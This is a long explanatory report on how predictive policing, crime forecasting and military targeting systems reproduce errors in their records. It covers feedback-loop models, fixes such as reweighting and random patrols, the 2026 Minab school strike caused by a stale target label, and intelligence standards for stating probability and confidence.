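Here μ is the square's background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. If θ is 0.5 and ω is 0.1, for example, a crime recorded today adds 0.045 to tomorrow's expected number of crimes and 0.0025 to the number 30 days from now. The formula doesn't include race or income, but it treats recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes that occurred, so it reproduces any bias in the records.

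Lum and Isaac identified the squares the algorithm would have flagged for extra patrols on each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced this targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was similar in all three groups. According to a column from the American Mathematical Society, it was slightly higher among white residents, at just over 15 percent.

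That disparity appeared without any feedback. In a second simulation, the researchers assumed that extra patrols would find more crime, so they added 20 percent to the crimes recorded in each flagged square and used the higher counts in the next day's data. The forecasts for flagged squares then rose further and further above those for other squares. Because the 20 percent was an assumption, the simulation shows how a feedback loop could develop but not how fast it would in a real city.

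The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. The company also told Mic (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*) that it did not forecast drug crimes because they "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods". This is a fair defence of the product, but in making it the company accepts the researchers' main point about the data.

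In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied to other critics, some of whom had objected that people don't always use drugs where they live. She answered that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors. This answer is incomplete, because police may catch people carrying drugs in the street, far from where they use them. A national survey may also fit Oakland poorly. But these errors would have to be very large to explain a 200-fold difference.

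### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for one district and black for the other. Every day follows the same steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the district of that colour.
2. Let the officer find a crime with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
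3. Return the ball to the urn, and if the officer found a crime, add another of the same colour.

The officer therefore visits each district in proportion to its share of the records. In the model, officers who visit a district find crime at the true rate, which is a generous assumption about the police.

If the two districts have equal crime rates, the officer's visits settle at a random split rather than the even one they should reach. The split follows a beta distribution determined by the number of balls of each colour at the start. With ten of each, the red district's final share has a 95 percent chance of falling between about 29 and 71 percent. Two identical districts could thus end up with 65 and 35 percent of the visits, and the records would appear to justify the difference.

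If two districts' crime rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually gets all the police visits. Ensign and colleagues give an example in which the rates are 10 and 11 percent. The second district has 52.4 percent of the crime, but its share of the visits approaches 100 percent.

This drift can be very slow. If the department keeps every record and starts with ten for each district, it would need about 350 billion records, ignoring chance, before the second district received 90 percent of the visits. The drift is much faster when old records expire, as they do in real programs. Ensign and colleagues trained the algorithm on only the latest 180 days of data in their simulation of PredPol.

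Suppose that a department makes 1,000 patrols a month and divides them between North and South in proportion to the crimes its officers recorded the month before. A patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in North and an 11 percent chance in South. The department begins with an even split. On average, this happens:

| Month | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Crimes recorded in North | Crimes recorded in South |
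|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 6 | 383 | 617 | 38 | 68 |
| 12 | 260 | 740 | 26 | 81 |
| 24 | 100 | 900 | 10 | 99 |
| 36 | 34 | 966 | 3 | 106 |
| 48 | 11 | 989 | 1 | 109 |

The split in the second month is right. The department then overshoots because it treats all of South's extra records as evidence of extra crime, when some come from the extra patrols. After two years, the records show about ten times as much crime in South as in North. Total recorded crime has also risen, from 105 to 109, so the police chief may conclude that the program is working.

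The loop is even faster if the department sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime. South then gets all 1,000 patrols in the second month, and North produces no more records. PredPol's method is closer to this rule, since it flags the squares with the highest forecasts. A criminal could also exploit the rule. If the two counts were almost equal, a few false reports might send the patrols to the other district, and the officers' own discoveries would then keep them there. Neither study tested deliberate manipulation.

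Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model on the Oakland data, using the two areas with the most recorded drug crime. The areas had 609 and 379 recorded incidents, and the researchers estimated 3.69 and 2.82 daily incidents of drug use there. Based on these estimates, the first area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols. But in simulations of 1,000 days, where each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day, the first area's share moved towards 100 percent.

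Victims' reports weaken the loop because they arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered incidents equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear. If residents of both Oakland areas report crime at the true rate, their formula gives the first area about 60 percent of the patrols instead of 56.7 percent. PredPol's algorithm was less stable than the urn model. Over 300 simulated years, its forecasts varied widely between runs, and it remained susceptible to the loop even with many reported incidents.

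### Correcting for where officers went

If a department sends 90 percent of its patrols to South, it should expect to find most of its crime there. Ensign and colleagues therefore discard discovered incidents in proportion to how likely officers were to be in that district. In this case the department would discard 90 percent of South's records and 10 percent of North's. The chance of adding a record for each district becomes:

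North: (share of visits to North) × (crime rate in North) × (share of visits to South)

South: (share of visits to South) × (crime rate in South) × (share of visits to North)

Both lines contain the same two shares, so they differ only in the crime rates. In month 24 of the example, the department would keep about 9.9 of South's 99 records and 9 of North's 10. South would then have 52.4 percent of the remaining records, its true share of crime.

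Survey statisticians achieve the same result without discarding anything, by dividing each area's count by the chance of observing a crime there. South's 99 records become 99/0.9, or 110, and North's 10 become 10/0.1, or 100. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952.

The correction changes only a program's input data, so a department could use it without access to the vendor's code. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to their PredPol simulation, the forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the right split. The correction should be applied only to incidents that officers discovered, because reports from residents don't depend on patrols and discarding them in the same way would introduce a new error.

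The correction accounts for how often officers visit a district, but not for how they behave there. If officers search twice as many people per patrol in South, they may record twice as much drug possession, and South will still look worse after the correction. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if recorded crime doesn't follow the true rates. The correction also needs some patrols in every district. By month 48, the estimate for North depends on about one record, and if North had no patrols, there would be no records to reweight.

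A department can avoid this by sending some patrols to random districts. In the urn model, an officer who went to a random district each day would learn the true rates, because the records would no longer influence the visits. Random patrols take time that officers could have spent in places with more crime, so a department might make only 50 of its 1,000 monthly patrols random, or about 25 for each district.

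That would be enough to expose a large error. If South really had ten times as much crime as North, say rates of 20 and 2 percent, two months of random patrols would have a better than 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the patrols found similar amounts of crime in both districts, the chief would have good reason to doubt the records. But the department would need about 15,000 random patrols in each district, which would take 50 years, to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 11 and 10 percent.

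### The randomised trial in Los Angeles

The best evidence against the fear that predictive policing biases arrests comes from real patrols. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and patrolled them when they had time. A random draw decided whether they got a map made by PredPol's algorithm or by a human analyst, and they didn't know which. The comparison covered 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days.

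The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. If the choice of map had no effect, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 70 percent of the time across the divisions and about 40 percent of the time inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division did not rise on algorithm days.

Inside the boxes, however, officers made about twice as many arrests on algorithm days as on analyst days. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Relative to reported crime, arrests were no more common in the algorithm's boxes than in the analysts'. In one division, Foothill, they were less common, with 8.5 arrests per 100 crimes in the algorithm's boxes and 14.9 in the analysts'.

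The paper discloses that Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol and were directors of the company. Because it used random assignment, the comparison is more credible than an ordinary company evaluation, but there were several things it could not detect.

The trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, not with the true distribution of crime. If analysts already sent too many patrols to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, the trial would find no difference if the algorithm did the same. Brantingham and colleagues say that their results cannot establish whether the arrests themselves were biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest. They think it unlikely that these rose while arrests stayed the same, but could not rule it out.

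The design was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, which takes weeks or months to develop. The maps alternated at random from day to day, and the analysts could use all the information available to their division. A record from an algorithm day could therefore influence an analyst's map the following week. Any slow drift would have affected both sides of the comparison.

The program forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report. Ensign and colleagues' model predicts a much weaker loop for such crimes than for drug possession, so the trial and the Oakland simulation don't contradict each other. Brantingham and colleagues write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a program uses data on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

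### Crime forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Stand-alone products of this kind have largely disappeared in the United States, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, published in July 2026. The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, after their inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica, and SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, later took over its clients. SoundThinking now offers forecasting as part of a wider set of tools, which vendors tend to market as "data fusion" or "real-time intelligence".

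The evidence that forecasting reduces crime is thin. The R Street Institute cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met its strictest standard. It also describes an analysis which found that about 23,600 Geolitica forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, almost never matched reported crime. This is some evidence against a strong feedback loop in Plainfield, because self-confirming forecasts should have matched the records more often. But the loop could not have operated if officers ignored the forecasts, and the result might be different for crimes that officers discovered themselves.

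The institute is more positive about risk terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from features of a place such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. The method can flag a street before police have recorded any crime there, which should make it less dependent on past patrols. Analysts still need crime records to learn which features matter, so some of that dependence remains.

Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned systems that predict criminal behaviour by profiling individuals, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places.

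Other governments are expanding place-based systems. Ali described one in November 2026 in *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time*. The UK government announced in August 2025 that it wanted an AI crime map of England and Wales by 2030, using information from police, councils and social services. Biometric Update's *UK govt building on live facial recognition, announces predictive policing prototype* gave April 2026 as the date for a prototype. According to *UKRI launch a £50m research and innovation programme to make Britain's streets safer*, the next phase will develop a street-by-street map of where thefts, crimes against shops, knife crime, anti-social behaviour and violence against women and girls cluster.

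The risk of a loop will probably vary among these crimes, because shops and victims report many thefts, while officers find many knives by searching people. A map that combined thefts and knife offences without recording how police learned of each incident would make Ensign and colleagues' correction impossible. Campaigners already object to such tools. Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance* announced public meetings in three English cities for autumn 2026 about the "crime-predicting" technologies that local forces use.

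### Satellites, phones and the number of looks

Intelligence services also choose where to look, and at least once a change in that choice probably helped mislead them. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. They relied heavily on satellite pictures of tanker trucks at suspected sites, because Iraq had used trucks of that type to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. The analysts saw more of this activity from March 2002, but the United States had begun photographing suspected sites more often that same month, and some analysts didn't know this.

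Part of the apparent increase in trucks may therefore have come from taking more pictures. Eleven sightings in 110 pictures is the same rate as five in 50. At one important site, the Al Musayyib barracks, the analysts had no regular earlier pictures for comparison. Iraq had in fact destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991.

The Iraqi case is only half of a feedback loop. The extra pictures influenced the conclusion, but they resulted from a decision to pay more attention to Iraqi weapons, not from the truck sightings.

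Some evidence also suggests that old priorities shape the archives from which models learn. In Breaking Defense's *AI's Data Hunger Will Drive Intelligence Collection*, David Spirk, then the Pentagon's chief data officer, said in 2020 that urgent tactical needs had driven American collection in the Middle East and Afghanistan. His main concern was that nobody had organised the data for machine learning. Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, worried about gaps in coverage. Pomerleau reported that she asked whether a model trained to find ballistic missiles using only pictures of North Korea would find other countries' missiles. Her example was hypothetical, and neither official described a model that had directed collectors back to the places its training data came from.

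The public evidence on phone surveillance is similarly limited. The SKYNET researchers added phones from the NSA's reports to their examples of couriers, and such reports tend to cover people the agency has already chosen to investigate. But the slides describe an experiment, and they don't show that the NSA monitored phones because of their scores and then retrained the model on what it heard.

An intelligence service that lets a model direct its satellites could use the same precautions as a police department. It could record how often it photographed each site, including the times it saw nothing, and divide the number of sightings by the number of pictures. It could also use a small share of satellite passes to photograph randomly chosen sites, though this would leave fewer passes for bases it already had reason to watch.

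## Minab: an outdated label in a fast targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and an American target database still listed it as military about ten years after a fence had separated it from the base.

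No published account suggests that anyone deceived the system with a decoy, false signal or planted data. The label was presumably correct when an analyst first attached it, but nobody updated it when the use of the building changed. Most of the public information about how this happened comes from anonymous officials, since the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

### The strike and the death toll

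AP (2026) reconstructed the morning from videos, satellite images, human rights reports and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and staff at the school phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Some pupils were still waiting when the compound came under attack. The strikes hit at least five buildings, including the school. The provincial governor said the attack happened at about 10:45, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

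Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out, so outside investigators had to count the dead from a distance. AP reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, identified 157 victims by name. The other figures in the table come from *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) for the United Nations mission and the prosecutor, The New York Times (2026) for the early Iranian figure, and Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, for Iranian state media.

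| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157–168 | 123 identified |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian officials, in March | at least 175 | most |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in July | 182 | 168 |

The UN mission's figures match the numbers Airwars identified, so the two counts may not be independent. The figure of 168 children is probably a mistake that spread through repetition. According to AP, Iranian state media had given 168 as the total number of dead, and neither Airwars nor the prosecutor found nearly that many children.

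The weapon was almost certainly American. Eight munitions experts reviewed a video for The Washington Post and identified a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. On 11 March, The New York Times reported the preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, citing officials and others who knew of it. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that out-of-date intelligence appeared to be involved, though they may have been relying on the same inquiry.

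### From naval building to school

The evidence about the building is the strongest in the case because several news organisations separately examined satellite pictures of it. CNN described a 2013 picture in which the building and the base share one compound. The New York Times found that a fence had separated them by 2016. Its pictures also showed that nearby watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on the asphalt and the walls coloured blue and pink. The Washington Post saw a play area in Google Earth imagery from 2017. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua's summary of CNN's reporting, says people were apparently playing in the yard by December 2025. The school also had a website.

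The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the American armed forces with intelligence on foreign militaries, keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and a particular agency is responsible for keeping the information under that number up to date. A person who knew the targeting process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war. If responsibility was unclear even to someone who knew the process, that may partly explain why the entry was out of date.

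People briefed on the inquiry told *The New York Times* that the DIA's coding labelled the school as a military target when it reached CENTCOM, whose officers then created the strike coordinates. Accounts differ on the kind of target. One of *The Washington Post*'s sources said the United States had identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the school was listed as a naval facility.

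At least one analyst had noticed the change. A US official told AP that someone had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that word had not spread widely enough among the agencies and military staffs involved. *The Los Angeles Times*, as summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, gave the year as 2019 and said the information went no further because the analyst had recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. At least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. CNN, as cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), reported that a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes. This is probably the same event, since the analyst could have noticed the changes while using that tool.

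According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several more times without updating the entry. The Decoder also cites The New York Times as reporting that the pictures used were seven years old. If so, their age can't be the whole explanation, because a picture from 2019 would have shown the fence, the entrances and the play area. Either nobody looked closely at the building, or people who had already read the label "military" saw nothing in the picture to contradict it.

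The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected sites, which might have protected the school. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon office that was updating the lists, told AP that people there knew they were out of date, and that the work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. Bryant does not say whether the Minab school was on one of them.

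### Warnings about old information

In July, CNN reported, citing three anonymous sources, that senior commanders had received database warnings that the intelligence behind many Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (the wording is from Common Dreams, a news site that summarised the report). Two of the three sources said the commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The many articles that repeated the story add no other sources, so it rests on these three people. CENTCOM did not respond when The New Arab asked about it.

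According to Xinhua's summary, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks after it began. With little time, analysts first updated entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that seemed the most immediate threat to American forces. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for the school, stayed unchanged, and some were ten years old.

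Checking launchers first made sense because they can be moved within the hour. But a fixed building's coordinates stay correct for decades while its use may change completely, and ranking entries by the threat to American forces doesn't identify those where a mistake would kill the most civilians. The analysts could have checked the oldest entries near homes and schools before the others. Commanders could also have left unchecked buildings off the list for the first day. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so they largely set the deadline themselves.

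Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA for years before that, The New York Times reported, because the agency concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. President Trump then made the navy one of the main targets of the war, so the campaign relied on a part of the archive that analysts had had less reason to maintain.

Official procedure included other checks. When the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify it against newer pictures from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Lawyers review targets, and a three-star commander usually approves them. An optional procedure called target vetting tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told *The Los Angeles Times* that no commander could conceivably skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before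 the war, but it is not known whether it vetted them. Three people familiar with vetting told *The Washington Post* that older targets may not have been vetted again because of the operation's speed and size.

### How an old entry can look new

The official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing faults in the system in 2020. Xinhua reported that both MIDB and MARS showed that the Iranian entries needed updating.

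The Maven Smart System draws its target lists from such entries. A former senior defense official explained the process to *The Guardian* (Lowell, in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*). Specialists designate a building as a possible target years in advance, with several layers of oversight, but may not review it again until someone considers a strike. Planners can then generate a list in Maven, sometimes with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, and reorder it by criteria such as distance or the probability of destroying each target.

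Software that merges records usually matches them by an identifying number or a location. In an invented example, the database lists site 4071 as a naval facility, which an analyst last examined in 2013. The software adds this morning's satellite picture, the distance to the nearest destroyer and a suitable missile, and shows the planner the result as one row. The row is a minute old, but its most important entry, the label "naval facility", is 13 years old. The planner will see this only if the designers carried the date over from the database. A date can also mislead. If a clerk corrected the spelling of the site's name in 2024, the record could truthfully read "last modified 2024" even though nobody had examined the site since 2013.

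A doubt noted in an unconnected tool doesn't appear in the row, so the planner can't tell whether anyone had doubts. If "naval facility" also appears in the target folder and the Maven list, the repetition doesn't corroborate the label, just as the Pravda network's many copies of one article don't corroborate the article.

Sorting the list can push a stale entry upwards. Imagine that a planner ranks targets by importance multiplied by the chance of destroying them. A mobile launcher with an importance of 0.9 and a 30 percent chance of destruction scores 0.27. A building with an importance of only 0.4 scores 0.38, because it can't move and a missile has a 95 percent chance of destroying it. The designers could add a discount for age:

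score = importance × chance of destroying the target × (1 − r)ᵗ

Here r is the share of sites that change their use each year, and t is the number of years since someone last checked. If r is 2 percent and t is 13, the last term is 0.77, so about 230 of every 1,000 such labels would be wrong. Yet the building's score falls only to 0.29, which still ranks it above the launcher. Such a discount makes a possible school a slightly less valuable target, but the law forbids attacking a school in civilian use. A better rule would block every entry above a certain age until someone has looked at a recent picture.

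The public does not know how Maven displayed the Minab entry in February, or whether the warnings in the older databases appeared beside it. Merging the records helped hide the problem if the warnings did not appear. Otherwise, the commanders had them on the screen and went ahead anyway. Sources told CNN that commanders knew of the warnings, which makes it harder to blame the display alone.

### The dispute over AI's part

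*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in Semafor on 18 March, contradicted many critics' immediate suspicion that AI was at fault. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people who knew aspects of the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite pictures to build target lists. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the base in Minab would have been a fixed target chosen long in advance. A week earlier, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

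A very similar error occurred before any such system existed. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Old maps contributed to the error, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its workforce was "spread thin".

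In September, Bloomberg gave a different account, based on officials familiar with the unreleased inquiry's findings. It listed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed schedules and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision, which was his opinion and not a finding of the inquiry.

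Bloomberg's account of what investigators concluded deserves more weight than Semafor's, because it appeared six months later and drew on people who knew the findings. The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest, since a "recommendation" may mean only that Maven put an existing entry near the top of a list. The label was wrong before Maven received it. Maven's difficulty recognising objects in pictures hardly matters here, because nobody has reported that it misread an image of the school. A human signature at the end does not settle the question, because the person who signs may see little except what the software has selected.

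AI may have contributed more through speed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March that AI tools can turn work that took hours or days into seconds. If software triples the number of candidate targets and the number of reviewers stays the same, they have a third as much time for each one. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible.

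Slower planning might not have saved the school. The base had probably been on American lists for years, and a former senior defense official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if it had not been. A staff working with paper maps could have copied the same entry, as the Belgrade case suggests. The evidence indicates that AI did not create the false label. Reliance on AI plausibly made people less likely to catch it, and the inquiry may have found this, but the public accounts do not identify a check that someone skipped because of the software.

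### Could AI have caught the mistake?

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error. Software can compare old and new pictures pixel by pixel, and a simple internet search could have found the school. Some targeting experts told *The Los Angeles Times* that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag doubtful targets for a person to examine.

Such a check seems worthwhile even if most of its flags are wrong. Suppose that ten of 5,000 targets have become civilian sites, such as schools or clinics, and that the comparison finds eight of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Reviewers would receive about 258 flags, of which only eight, or 3 percent, would be right. At half an hour each, reviewing the flags would take 129 hours, compared with 2,500 hours to examine every target. The check would still miss two civilian sites, perhaps because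 no public map showed them.

An opponent could abuse the same check by labeling a barracks as a school on a public map. A flag should therefore prompt a closer look rather than automatically remove the target. A model trained on the military's own labels would be a worse check, since it might learn the same mistakes.

The larger problem with the argument is that an analyst had already noticed the school in 2019, but the observation never reached the people who chose the targets. Better detection would have helped only if its results had reached those people and they had acted on them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, held the command responsible. He told *The Los Angeles Times* that there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, and that targeting had decayed as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people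 to fill targeting jobs.

### What the government has said

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Trump said on 7 March that Iran had hit the school. Lowell reports that this claim came from an early CIA assessment that the missile was not a Tomahawk, because its fins seemed too low. The CIA realised its mistake within 24 hours from videos taken at other angles, but the president had already settled on the explanation. In late June he said "I don't think it was us". In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that there could be a conclusive report.

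Hegseth has said that the United States never targets civilians and that the report will come out "when the appropriate time is right". Cooper came closest to an admission when he testified on 19 May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. He also told Congress the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

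According to Cohen, a general from outside CENTCOM led the inquiry and submitted his findings in April. CENTCOM then held on to them. An official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. Other sources told him that CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, though commanders still bombing Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. By early July the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the third stage of its usual damage assessment, a full review of all the intelligence on a strike. The official said that the inquiry replaced that stage.

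In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the report before the midterm elections of 3 November, and that it had been all but finished for months (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not published it as of early December. The UN mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Shalev, the investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

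### Changes to Maven and CENTCOM's reviews

CENTCOM has changed its procedures without waiting for publication. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. CENTCOM has also added more publicly available information and tightened the reviews that targets must pass before a strike.

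These changes address the right weaknesses, but no one has published a test of how many outdated entries the new version finds or how many accurate ones it flags by mistake. Officials also say that Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the building from one strike list, the original entry may still list it as a naval facility when another command draws up its own list. CENTCOM's commanders reportedly bypassed similar warnings in February, so a flag's value depends on whether anyone is allowed to approve the strike before an analyst responds to the flag.

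## How confidence should be stated and checked

A commander who sees a warning flag on a target learns that something may be wrong with the entry, but not how likely an error is or how good the evidence is. Intelligence services had rules for stating both before AI became common in their work. The failed 2002 assessments of Iraq's weapons strongly influenced the British and American rules.

### Likelihood and analytic confidence

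*Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Directive 203, sets out the American rules. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. An analyst who states a likelihood must use one of two sets of seven terms, and each term has a percentage range. British analysts use a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick. It comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), an office the government created after an official review of the Iraq failure.

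| American terms | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely; probable | 55–75% |
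| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

Adjacent American bands share an endpoint, so an analyst who estimates exactly 20 percent can write "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, so an analyst who estimates 38 percent has to round up or down. The scales differ most in the middle. An event with a 42 percent chance is "unlikely" in an American report and a "realistic possibility" in a British one, which sounds much more alarming.

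Analytic confidence is a rating, separate from the probability given to a judgment, of how well the sources and reasoning support that judgment. It is usually low, moderate or high. Suppose one analyst has tossed a coin 1,000 times and seen about 500 heads. Another has never seen the coin and has heard that it may be bent, but not which way. Both might put the chance of heads at 50 percent, but the first has far better grounds and would need much more evidence to change the figure.

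Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them. A hurried reader of "We have low confidence that an attack is very likely" may conclude that an attack is unlikely, when the analyst meant that the little evidence available points to an attack. The analyst could instead write, "An attack is very likely. Our confidence in this judgment is low because it rests on one informant."

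### How readers and reviewers apply the standard

Words alone convey probabilities badly. In 1951 an American estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible for it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled asking the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

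An official scale helps mainly if readers see the range beside the probability term. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle et al., 2019) tested the Directive 203 terms in an online experiment with 924 participants. Without a guide, participants' interpretations matched the official ranges 32 percent of the time on average. This rose to 66 percent when the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Making the scale available through a click or a pop-up brought no substantial improvement. Ministers may interpret the terms differently from online participants, and about a third of interpretations didn't match the official ranges even with brackets, but adding them takes almost no effort.

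Reviewers also disagree about whether a report meets the standard. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using criteria from Directive 203. Individual scores were unreliable despite training. Averages across several people were much more reliable, and the researchers recommended at least three reviewers per report.

A report can meet the standard and still be wrong, so services also need to compare forecasts with events. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) did this for 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts' probabilities were very good, and they erred mostly by being too cautious. The results are encouraging about human analysts, but the study covered strategic forecasts, not judgments that depended on a model's output.

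### What a model's score leaves out

A model's confidence score looks like a probability because it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a detector draws a box in a satellite picture of a wood and gives it a score of 0.93 for "missile launcher". The analyst needs the probability that a working launcher is there. The score equals that probability only if 93 percent of earlier boxes with similar scores were right, under conditions like today's, and the people who checked them counted only working launchers as correct. The US Air Force's overconfident missile detector shows how widely the score and the probability can differ.

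Even a well-calibrated score gives only the probability that the object in the picture is a launcher. The decision-maker wants to know whether the neighbouring country is preparing to attack, but armies also move launchers for exercises. If a launcher in that wood meant preparation for an attack one time in five, even a certain detection would make preparation only 20 percent likely.

The score also does not measure analytic confidence, because the calculation leaves out the quality of the sources. A blurred picture from last year, a sharp one from this morning and a doctored one could all produce 0.93, but an analyst who knew their origins would rate them very differently.

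### Checking ten predictions

Engineers and analysts can check their probabilities in the same way, by recording them and finding out what was true. Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency, so that claims made at 80 percent come true about 80 percent of the time. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the average squared error of n predictions:

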